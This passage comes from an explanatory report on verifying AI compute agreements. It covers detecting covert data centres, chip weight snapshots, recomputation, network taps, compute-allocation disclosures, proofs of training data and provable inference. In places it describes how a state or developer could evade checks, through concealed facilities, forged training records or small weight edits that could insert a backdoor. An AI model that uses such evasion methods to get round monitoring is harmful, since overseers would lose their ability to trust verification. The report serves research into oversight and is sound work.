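If *r* were 1 per cent, an invented figure, the chance of a report within the year would be 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. The weak point is the assumption that people decide independently. Everyone at a site may face the same threats or share the same loyalties, in which case 200 people could be little more likely to produce a report than 20.

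### Intelligence agencies

National intelligence agencies can work without the inspected party's consent, whether they are intercepting communications or placing instruments near a suspected site.

Intercepted network traffic would probably be a weak clue. The chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, but nearly all of it stays on the facility's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the outside traffic as modest and intermittent, and think concealment could remove even that.

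Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the facility, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't search a whole country. They might be most useful for underground facilities, which don't appear in photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate a size limit for either method, and agencies are unlikely to publish their own estimates.

### What a determined state might hide

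The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, a verifier could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. No test supports this judgement, and they describe the question as under-investigated.

A second estimate comes from a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI development. The group, made up of AI forecasters, recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that governments will take it. The supplement estimates that China could secretly keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute out of such a deal (80 per cent interval), as quoted in the discussion of AI Futures Project's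 *Plan A*, a list of further research topics.

The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies well, and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well. It also counts chips as hidden if the United States has no "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, so American officials might have strong suspicions about some of them.

One participant in the same discussion puts the median estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is 15 times the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.5 million is a total for a whole country, and another participant points out that it does not allow for detection. It is closer to an estimate of how many chips could disappear from the records than of how many could run unnoticed for years. It also refers to a much larger stock of chips. For 1.5 million to be at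 most 1.4 per cent of the world's compute, the total would have to be at least 107 million, more than five times the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

Spreading so many chips across facilities would also give a verifier many chances to find one. Housing 1.5 million H100-equivalents in facilities of 10,000 each would take 150 facilities. If the verifier had a 1 per cent chance of finding each facility, and those chances were independent, it would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one.

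Other descriptions of Plan A give slightly different figures. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for it but is not a listed author, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is close to the top of the supplement's range, so his estimate looks cautious. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. This concentration would make verification easier if states did declare them, but the figure doesn't measure how well anyone could find undeclared ones.

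The supplement's range may be too low. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3 per cent of the world's compute, more than twice the range's upper limit. The comparison is imperfect because Plan A assumes much stricter enforcement than existed in those years, and some smuggled chips may be in ordinary data centres that China would declare. But it does show how much depends on competent enforcement.

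AI Futures Project says many of its team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and that it remains substantially uncertain. It would like to speed up work on lie detectors and other tools. A reliable lie detector would make interviews a much stronger check, but the group wants the technology developed openly so that no single government controls it.

A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is more confident, and puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 per cent. This is an informal guess about a world where governments have already dismantled the chip supply chain and are presumably watching each other closely.

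### How much is silence worth?

A verifier that uses all these methods and finds nothing can repeat the calculation from the example of the eleventh data centre, now with several methods instead of one. Let *p* be the probability that a covert data centre exists, as judged before the search, and *m* the probability that every method would miss it. If the methods never raise false alarms, then

> probability that it exists, after silence = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

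Suppose that *p*, the initial probability that a covert data centre exists, is 10 per cent, and that the verifier has five channels: satellites, electricity records, inspections, insiders and intelligence. Each has a 50 per cent chance of detecting such a facility if there is one. If the channels are independent, the chance that all five miss it is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32. If none of them detects one, the probability that it exists falls from 10 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

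If the five channels provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, *m* is 1 in 4 and the probability falls only to about 2.7 per cent, nearly eight times as high as with five independent channels.

Channels can easily overlap this badly. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a covert facility is so small or so well concealed that no channel could find it. Otherwise, each channel has an independent two in three chance of finding it. Every channel still has a 50 per cent chance overall (¾ × ⅔), so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. But the chance that all five miss is now just over 25 per cent, and if they all find nothing, the probability that a covert facility exists remains about 2.7 per cent. Adding a sixth or a tenth channel with the same blind spot would hardly change this. The verifier would do better to look for a method that works on the facilities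 the others miss. Vibration sensors, for example, might help with an underground site if the verifier had some idea where to put them.

Finding nothing is also weaker evidence of absence for small facilities. If each of the five channels had only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, they would all miss it 59 per cent of the time, even if they were independent. Finding nothing would then lower the probability that such a site exists from 10 per cent to only 6.2 per cent. A verifier therefore needs a separate figure for each size of facility when it reports its confidence that nothing is hidden.

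A channel that the verifier could not use should not count as silent. If the state withheld its electricity records and refused inspections, only three channels would remain, and the probability after silence would be 1.4 per cent instead of 0.3. (This ignores whatever the refusals themselves suggest.)

The result also depends on the starting probability, which is partly a political judgement, although chip records can inform it. If many chips were missing without explanation, a verifier might reasonably start at 30 per cent. Finding no sign of a covert data centre through five independent channels would then lower the probability to 1.3 per cent. If the channels were equivalent to only two independent ones, it would fall to 9.7 per cent, which is almost as high as the starting probability in the first example.

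Further years without a detection are evidence against a covert data centre only if they bring new chances to detect one. Another satellite image of the same roof adds little if the first one looked ordinary. But new employees might talk even if earlier ones did not, and a project that has to replace worn-out chips could be discovered when it obtains them.

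## How can a verifier tell what declared chips have been doing?

Once a verifier has located and counted the declared chips, it still has to find out what they have been doing. It can draw up an account of the chips' time, much like the account of their number:

> available chip-hours = declared training + declared inference + idle time + unexplained hours

In an invented example, a data centre has 100,000 chips, or 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares 40 million chip-hours of training, 22 million of inference and 7 million of idle time, which leaves 3 million unexplained. The gap could be due to sloppy record-keeping or to an undeclared job using about 4,200 chips all month.

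Each entry needs its own evidence. The available hours follow from the chip count, and power meters can help confirm idle time because an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one. For declared work, the verifier must check that it took place and that it needed the hours assigned to it. If the declared training needed only 35 million of its 40 million assigned hours, the account would still balance, but 5 million hours of other work could go undetected. Recomputation helps with both checks because the verifier can time the part it reruns.

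The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things verifiers could check now or in the near future. That is plausible when a company cooperates with its auditors. But a rival state might falsify its records and tamper with its equipment, and researchers have designed most of the methods below for that case.

### Snapshots of the weights

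Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the scheme on which much later work builds. (Chinchilla was a language model from 2022.) It goes as follows:

1. **The chips keep traces.** At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip logs only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the copy. Anyone who later receives the copy can check it against the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash alone.
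2. **The developer keeps a training record.** It contains the training data in order, the settings, the starting point for the random numbers, and complete copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The verifier initially receives only hashes of this record.
3. **The verifier inspects a random sample of chips.** Inspectors check each chip's serial number, read its logged hashes and look for signs of tampering.
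4. **The verifier tests the records.** For every snapshot on a sampled chip, the developer must supply a training record that would have produced it. The verifier recomputes parts of the training to see whether the record is genuine.
5. **The verifier applies the rules.** Once it trusts the record, it can check the total FLOP, the data or whatever else the agreement restricts.

The scheme works because a particular set of weights is very unlikely to arise by chance. One sequence of data and settings almost inevitably produces it, so even a fragment of the weights is evidence about the whole training run.

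Chips could report their logs remotely, but Shavit does not think that would be enough against a state. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most such attacks leave damage that is hard to hide from an inspector, so the scheme includes physical inspection. An operator that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

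AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to recognise which jobs are training. Until somebody finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the verifier could draw conclusions only about the rest. In the use account, hours on exempt chips would count as unexplained unless another method covered them.

Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote. The stock is now far larger, so a scheme that works only on chips with those features would initially leave many more chips uncovered than it would have then.

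### How many samples are enough?

A verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip. If a fraction *f* of the possible samples would reveal a violation, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the violation with probability *p*, the verifier therefore needs

> n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

If 1 per cent of samples would reveal the violation, the verifier needs about 230 samples for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If only 0.1 per cent would, it needs about 2,300 for the same chance. Raising the detection probability from 90 to 99 per cent doubles these numbers.

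The formula applies to samples of chips, training segments or stretches of network traffic. It assumes that the inspected party can't predict which samples the verifier will choose, and that the verifier recognises every revealing sample. If the verifier recognised only half of them, it would need about twice as many samples.

For chip inspections, *f* is the share of chips that took part in the violation, multiplied by the chance that such a chip logged a snapshot. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. About 95 per cent of the chips in a forbidden run would then have logged at least one within 30 days. The number of inspections needed for a 90 per cent detection probability depends heavily on the size of the run and the size of the stock:

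| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

In the last row, a run occupies 4,030 of 10 million chips, or 0.04 per cent. After the adjustment for missing snapshots, *f* is about 0.038 per cent, and the formula gives roughly 6,000 inspections. A run the size of GPT-3 would use so few of those chips that inspectors would have to examine the equivalent of a quarter of all chips every year. Random inspection is therefore practical for the largest runs but not for small ones.

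These figures are cautious in one respect, because they assume the violator gets full rated speed from every chip. Real training runs are less efficient and need more chips, which gives inspectors more chances to find one of them. Using fewer chips for longer would barely help a violator, since each chip would face more inspections.

The figures also make the scheme look more effective than it is. A snapshot from early in a forbidden run is not incriminating, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the training threshold. Shavit therefore claims the stated detection probability only for runs of at least twice the threshold. A verifier that wants to catch smaller violations can halve the threshold in its calculation, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

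Several companies might also contribute a few chips each to one run, perhaps because their government had told them to. The verifier would then have to treat all their chips as a single stock. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that finding a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere within 30 days of its completion would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

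The task looks manageable by this comparison, and the world's compute is still below the 30 million H100-equivalents that Shavit assumed. But if the training threshold stays the same, the number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's compute. The estimate also assumes that the verifier already has a reliable list of chips to sample from.

### Running part of the work again

Recomputing an entire training run would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit adapts a method called Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that a model is theirs. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the weights from the earlier one, and trains on the declared data for the declared number of steps. It then measures how far the result is from the later checkpoint. The segment passes if

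> distance(recomputed weights, declared weights) < tolerance

The verifier has to allow some tolerance because tiny hardware differences cause two runs of the same training to diverge. A tight tolerance causes false alarms, and a loose one may let false records pass.

Sampling saves compute, but only if the checkpoints are close together. Suppose a run has 100,000 segments and 1 per cent of them are false. Rerunning 230 randomly chosen segments would give a 90 per cent chance of including a false one, and would take about 0.2 per cent of the original run's compute. If the same run had only 1,000 segments, the verifier would have to rerun about a fifth of it for the same chance. But each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. At 1 terabyte each, 100,000 checkpoints would fill 100 petabytes, and the developer would have to keep them until the verifier had finished.

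The harder problem is that a false record might pass. Researchers have produced false records that passed the original Proof-of-Learning test. Shavit's proposal needs a stronger test, which he calls Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It should accept nearly all true records, and making a false record that passes should take more than some stated amount of computing time. That amount has to be very high, because a state might willingly spend more on hiding a run than on the run itself. Shavit left the design of such a test as an open problem.

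He suggests two rules. Developers would have to start each run from random weights generated by a known procedure, so that the verifier could confirm where the run began and count its full length. They would also have to log a hash of their data and settings before training, so they couldn't choose a convenient record afterwards. The second rule is difficult to apply in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

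Inference should be easier to check, since each request is a short, separate job that the verifier can run again with the declared model. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for monitoring AI data centres, one contributor suggests starting with inference. Until methods for training are ready, verifiers would rely on audits of finished models. (What such checks can prove about the identity of a model or dataset is the subject of the next section.)

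Recomputation also requires access to weights and data that a developer would not normally show anyone. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer loads the real training record into the cluster, which checks it against the earlier hashes, reruns the selected segments and reports only the result. The developer's overhead comes from pausing for snapshots, storing records and repeating computation. Shavit doesn't know how large it would be, but points out that developers would accept 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent.

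Shavit's paper presents a design without a working prototype. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026 to discuss recomputation and related methods. The field has grown since 2023, but the workshop still focused mainly on how to make these methods work under real conditions.

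### Recording the network

A verifier could learn what existing chips have been doing, without changing the chips, by recording the messages that pass between them. The draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines this with recomputation. Network taps copy the traffic, hash it and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it. Later, the verifier selects some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a sealed set of computers, which rerun the work and report only whether it agrees with the declaration.

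The hashes commit the operator to the evidence at the time of the work, so the operator can't replace it after learning which parts the verifier has chosen. The evidence could also help fill in the use account. Traffic that matches no declared job is a reason to look further, and heavy traffic from chips that the operator declared idle would contradict that declaration.

What a network tap can record depends on where it is. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, distinguishes traffic that crosses the edge of the data centre from traffic inside it. At the edge, a tap records the instructions, prompts and answers going in and out. On the storage network, it can show which datasets and weights the chips load or save. Between the chips, it records the intermediate results of the calculations, which makes it very hard to hide a job that depends on those links. A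 tap between racks misses traffic that stays within one rack.

Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of its price, and taps inside it about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million inside. These figures cover only the initial cost and don't come from an actual installation. Recomputation would cost extra. The target in the draft system design is a total below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent.

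The two estimates differ because of the volume of traffic. The chips exchange so many messages that a verifier would probably record a random sample of the links instead of all of them. Some of the shortest connections are copper cables, which are much harder to tap than optical fibre. Cankaya expects equipment to tap copper to take at least a year to reach manufacturing and to need help from the companies that make the network hardware.

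The main attraction is that neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. The verifier can supply its own taps, and the operator can attach a second tap to each one to see everything that leaves it. In the draft design, both sides also bring their own hardware for the critical steps of the recomputation and compare the results. They still have to trust the physical setup, so somebody must make sure that no cable bypasses a tap, that nobody swaps the equipment and that the sealed computers are sealed. The draft calls for cameras, sensors or possibly guards to continuously monitor everyone who enters the building.

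The draft design doesn't try to make cheating impossible. It assumes that a party to an agreement wants to appear compliant, and that the party will therefore be deterred if

> detection probability × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

This lowers the standard for the equipment, because the verifier needs to catch a cheat only once. But the argument weakens if a cheat can explain away what the verifier finds. A hash might fail to match because of a violation, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The parties would have to run tests to learn how often innocent mismatches occur, and agree in advance how to investigate any mismatch.

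Simpler systems try to identify the type of work from traffic patterns alone. These tests are less reliable because distributed training can spread a run over several sites with less communication between them, and reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference.

Much of the equipment already exists for other purposes. Cankaya notes that stock exchanges use fast, specialised network taps, and that medium-range programmable chips can calculate hashes quickly enough to keep up with the traffic. Work on AI verification is newer, and Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the people doing it as a small group of engineers. One company involved, Amodo Design, published notes on verification algorithms for training and inference in June 2026. Algorithms are some way from a system that has withstood serious attacks in a working data centre, and in April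 2026 Cankaya was still calling for demonstrations and pilots, beginning with inference.

### Secure chips and a shared data centre

Another option is to have the chips provide evidence of their own work. Companies such as Lucid Computing are pursuing this through secure software. It relies on Confidential Computing, the hardware feature that the UK AI Security Institute tried out with Anthropic and OpenMined, and on attestation, in which the chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of what software it has loaded. A verifier that trusts the key and has examined the software can accept the statement without seeing the data.

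Of the technical methods, this is the closest to ordinary commercial use. Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips already have the hardware for it, so their owners would not need to buy new chips. People can already use it at a limited scale to prove claims about computations that are not very sensitive. However, the UK pilot did not show that the protection would hold against a government that owned the chips and wanted to falsify the result.

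Attestation requires the verifier to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and everyone who could have obtained the key. The draft system design argues that rival states won't accept this, because a commercial supplier may be unable to resist pressure from a foreign government, let alone its own. That objection is much weaker when a regulator is checking companies in its own country, so attestation might be useful for domestic rules long before it is good enough for a treaty.

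Harack and colleagues at Oxford propose a shared data centre for confidential checks, which would serve the same purpose as Shavit's trusted cluster. Each side would satisfy itself that the building and its equipment worked as intended, rather than trust a supplier. The chips under inspection could stay where they were, and only the evidence needed for a check would have to enter the shared data centre.

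A shared facility reduces the number of places that both sides have to trust, but it makes a failure there more serious. A hidden weakness could expose one side's secrets or let the other side pass off a false result. The two states would have to secure the building during construction and throughout its use, and even then nobody can reliably prove that an advanced chip is free of hidden modifications. The facility remains a proposal, and using it for the most sensitive computations would require serious investment in security.

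### Disclosures of where the compute goes

In November 2026, forecasters made two proposals for a use account that AI companies could publish regularly. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors should check that the reports are correct and complete.

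Lifland thinks that almost any plan to slow AI development without switching off the chips needs such disclosures, even if the plan does not mention compute. Suppose a company must wait three months before using a new model internally. To verify the delay, an auditor has to know that none of the company's internal jobs are running the model, which requires an account of all the jobs.

Lifland also argues that limiting training runs alone could backfire. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the pause, and progress could jump when training resumed. To prevent this, an agreement would also have to limit the compute used for research, and a verifier would have to be able to measure that compute. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

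*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how the disclosures would work. The company first logs each job's chip-hours, chip type and time. For research, the log also identifies the code, the datasets and the person or AI agent that started the job. For inference, it identifies the model and records whether the output later went into training. It normally includes the conversation too, unless the company has agreed by contract to keep none of the customer's data. An auditor could see how much compute those customers used but not what they used it for.

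The company then converts all the chips into a common unit and classifies the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. The crucial distinction is between work that makes AI more capable and work that doesn't. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it contributes to capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that there is no crisp definition and that there would be many borderline cases. Their example of a company that is not holding back looks like this:

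| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In one example, a company that has agreed to slow down uses 20 per cent of its compute for capabilities work and 51 per cent for serving customers. It can therefore keep its chips in use and earn money from them while doing less to develop new models.

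The next step is to publish a disclosure, perhaps every two weeks. It would give the allocation, the methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from the work the company classified as unrelated to capabilities. By the sampling formula, if 10 per cent of that work (measured by compute) belonged in the capabilities category, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If 2 per cent did, the chance would be 45 per cent, although repeated disclosures would raise it. Readers would still have to recognise the misclassified project from the company's own description.

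Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal penalties. They suggest that companies could first report the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish, and later in their financial disclosures. Executives who risked punishment for a false figure would have a reason to check it carefully, but they might still lie, or their employees might deceive them.

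According to the draft design for network monitoring, however, such totals are of limited use. The split between training and inference is little help in checking whether a company has kept to more specific rules, such as which models it may use, so the design calls for evidence about every job. The disagreement is partly about purpose, because a verifier checking a cap on research compute does need the total. But an auditor can't establish the total without evidence about the jobs behind it, and logs that the company writes itself are weak evidence if the company is determined to cheat. Network taps or power meters would provide a check on those logs.

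Dean and Larsen agree that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have much stronger reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error in the reported allocation to about 6 per cent, even under that pressure. This most naturally means that about 6 per cent of a company's compute could be doing something other than what the disclosure states. It is not the probability that a violation escapes detection. The figure is their estimate for a future audit, and nobody has measured the error in a real one.

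On that reading, a company with 1 million H100-equivalents could misreport the use of about 60,000 of them. If capabilities work were capped at 20 per cent of compute, a company that reported using exactly 20 per cent could really be using 26 per cent, which is 30 per cent more than the cap allows. Under a cap of 10 per cent, which Lifland uses as an example, the same error would let it use 16 per cent, which is 60 per cent more than the cap allows.

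## Can a verifier confirm which models and datasets were used?

A use account can show that a job took 5 million chip-hours, but an agreement may also restrict what went into the job or what came out of it. The parties might ban certain training data or let companies serve customers only with models that evaluators have approved. To enforce such rules, the verifier has to check declarations about weights and datasets. Both are files, which are much easier to alter than chips, and an inspector can't tell one model's weights from another's by looking at them.

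### Fingerprints that fix a file

The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment. The developer runs a file through a hash function, the same kind of calculation that Shavit's scheme applies to snapshots, and publishes the result, a fingerprint that is typically 256 bits long however large the file is. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the developer later shows the verifier a file that matches, the developer has not swapped the file since publishing the fingerprint.

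Someone who guessed the whole file could use the fingerprint to confirm the guess, so developers can add a secret random number to the file before hashing it. For a dataset, the developer can hash each document separately and combine the hashes in a tree. The developer can then show the verifier one document and prove that the dataset included it, without showing the rest.

A commitment does not show how a developer used the file. The developer could commit to a harmless dataset and never train on it. A commitment also identifies a file's exact bits, so rounding a model's weights to save memory changes the fingerprint completely, even though the model behaves almost as before. An agreement would therefore have to define which changes create a new model that needs its own declaration.

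### Proof of training data

To check a declaration about data, the verifier needs evidence that the committed dataset produced the committed weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call any procedure that provides such evidence a "proof of training data". Their version is a partial answer to the problem that Shavit had left open, of how to test whether a training record is genuine. The developer gives the verifier its training record and code, and the verifier tests them without repeating the whole run:

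1. **The developer ties the run to the data.** Before training, it hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a number of its own choice, and hashes the result to get a "seed". A public random-number generator turns the seed into the model's initial weights and the order of the training data.
2. **The verifier recalculates the seed.** For this it needs only the hashes of the data. Changing one bit of one item would give different initial weights and a different order, so the developer can't easily finish a run and then look for a more acceptable dataset that leads to the same weights.
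3. **The verifier tests for memorisation.** It checks whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the data that the developer listed for that part of the run.
4. **The verifier measures how far the weights moved.** An unusually large jump between two checkpoints is a reason to look more closely.
5. **The verifier reruns suspicious segments.** This is recomputation, the most expensive step, and the verifier can afford it for only a small part of the run.

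The memorisation test relies on a side effect of training. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a piece of text, and the loss is usually lower on text that the model has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. For any item,

> memorisation = average loss on held-out data − loss on the item

Memorisation is the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on a passage from the training data, so losses of 3.20 and 3.05 (invented figures) would give 0.15. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation of a passage peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it and then fades, so a genuine record should show this pattern for each batch of data. The seed also determines which data the developer holds out, so the developer can't choose held-out text that skews the comparison.

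These tests only require running the model, not training it, and a 1 per cent sample of the data is enough. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests cost 1.3 per cent of the compute of the original run. Rerunning segments costs extra. To judge a rerun, the verifier calculates

> error = distance between rerun and declared weights ÷ average distance the two moved during the segment

An error of 0.05 means that the gap between the two results is 5 per cent of the movement the segment caused.

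### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues tried their tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights). They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and saved 18 checkpoints. They then made false records and checked whether the tests reacted:

| What was false in the record | What the tests showed |
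|---|---|
| It joined parts of two different runs | The weights jumped at the join, and memorisation of earlier data stopped abruptly |
| Some checkpoints were invented | The expected memorisation was missing, even in a 1 per cent sample |
| One segment included undeclared data: 50 per cent more of the same kind of text, or 5 per cent of computer code | Memorisation looked normal, but the weights moved suspiciously far and a rerun confirmed the problem |
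| One segment left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared data | A version of the memorisation test flagged the segment for a rerun |

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests would miss a modest amount of undeclared data confined to a few segments. The tests would also miss small changes made directly to the weights, which might be enough to insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). False reports of the training settings and combinations of several falsehoods might also defeat them. Choi and colleagues describe the tests as an opening proposal and do not prove that they are secure.

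The experiments were also tiny by current standards. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. That is roughly 1.5 million times less than the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of the most powerful systems of 2024. Choi and colleagues also examined published checkpoints of the open Pythia models, with up to 1 billion parameters. Memorisation was clearer in the larger models, which is encouraging, but it seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

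Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training leading models, is a more serious problem, as it is for Shavit's scheme. The procedure can handle data that arrive in large batches, with a new seed for each batch, but not data that the model generates continuously as it learns.

This work seems to have few direct successors. Most later cryptographic research on large models has focused on inference or small adjustments to existing models. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have discussed extending cryptographic proofs to the amount of compute used in training. Such proofs would help enforce a training threshold, but a correct FLOP total would not show which data was used.

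### Was anything else in the training data?

A developer who declares a dataset is claiming that the declaration is correct, meaning it trained the model on the listed data, and complete, meaning it used no other data. Completeness is much harder to check.

A verifier can test whether the model memorised a sample of the declared data. It can't do this for undeclared data, because it doesn't have the items. This is why the memorisation test didn't detect the data that Choi and colleagues added to a segment.

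A successful rerun is the best evidence that a segment contained only the declared data. If training on those data alone takes the model from one checkpoint to almost exactly the next, any undeclared data can account only for a difference within the verifier's error tolerance. This works only for segments that the verifier reruns. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and 3 of them contain undeclared data. Rerunning 50 at random would use 5 per cent of the original compute and have only about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. Unusually large weight changes may help the verifier choose which segments to rerun, but not if the undeclared additions are small.

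Small additions to the training data may matter too. In a training run on 10 trillion tokens, 1 billion tokens are only 0.01 per cent of the data, but they could hold thousands of books on a single dangerous subject. A discrepancy that would be negligible in a count of chips or FLOP might therefore be a serious violation of a rule about data.

The record must also cover the whole training run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, considers a developer that trains a model first on its own private data and then on the trust's. A record of only the second stage could be accurate but omit the earlier training. The paper proposes that developers give the trust encrypted checkpoints to check, but predicts that commercial concerns will make them reluctant. Choi and colleagues' procedure requires the initial weights to come from the seed,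 so a record that began with a partly trained model would fail.

Even if the developer supplies no record, the verifier can test whether a finished model was trained on particular data. An unusually low loss on a document suggests that it was. This evidence is weaker than it would be from a checkpoint saved during training, because memorisation fades as training continues. The loss may also be low for another reason, such as other sources quoting the document at length. A normal loss doesn't rule out training on the document, since the model may have seen it early and mostly forgotten it.

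### Data written by other models

Some training data come from other models. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text generated by a larger model. The record might pass every test, because the company did use that text and nothing else. But the new model will have learned some of what the larger one learned from its own training data, which the record does not list. If those data included material that the agreement prohibits, a true and complete list of the new model's data would not show it.

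The same problem affects training thresholds. A small model can gain abilities from a large one without repeating most of the large model's training. If an agreement counts only the FLOP of the final run, the small model may be well below the threshold even though its abilities depend on a run far above that threshold.

The parties could require developers to name the model behind each synthetic dataset and supply that model's training record. But that model may also have learned from synthetic text, so the verifier might have to work back through several generations of models. It might reach a model that belongs to another company, or one whose developer trained it before the agreement and kept no suitable record. Text from the web is also hard to trace, because people publish chatbot output without labelling it. An honest developer may not know how much of its data came from other models,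 so a rule requiring an exact figure would cause many false alarms.

### Which model wrote the reply?

A verifier may also need to know which model a company is running, because the company could serve a different model from the one evaluators approved. The model's replies alone would be poor evidence of the switch. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running looked tractable to participants.

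The methods that take the least compute require the verifier to have a copy of the weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) describes a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations that uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The fingerprint tolerates the small numerical differences between hardware that would make an ordinary hash useless. The verifier runs the declared model on the same text and compares the results. Ong et al. report no false positives or negatives in their tests, and checking was much faster than generating the original reply.

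If the weights have to stay secret, the developer can use a zkSNARK. This is a short cryptographic proof that someone performed a calculation correctly, and it reveals none of the secret numbers involved. Such proofs take a lot of computation to produce because a program has to translate the calculation into a huge system of equations. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) write that existing systems need too much computation to be practical, and they propose proofs that need less.

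On 2 November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that makes such proofs for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that they could eventually help to verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. It works like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Preparing it takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
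2. The model answers a request, and the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced this reply to this request.
3. Anyone with the commitment, the request and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. One H100 can generate proofs for about 110 tokens a second.

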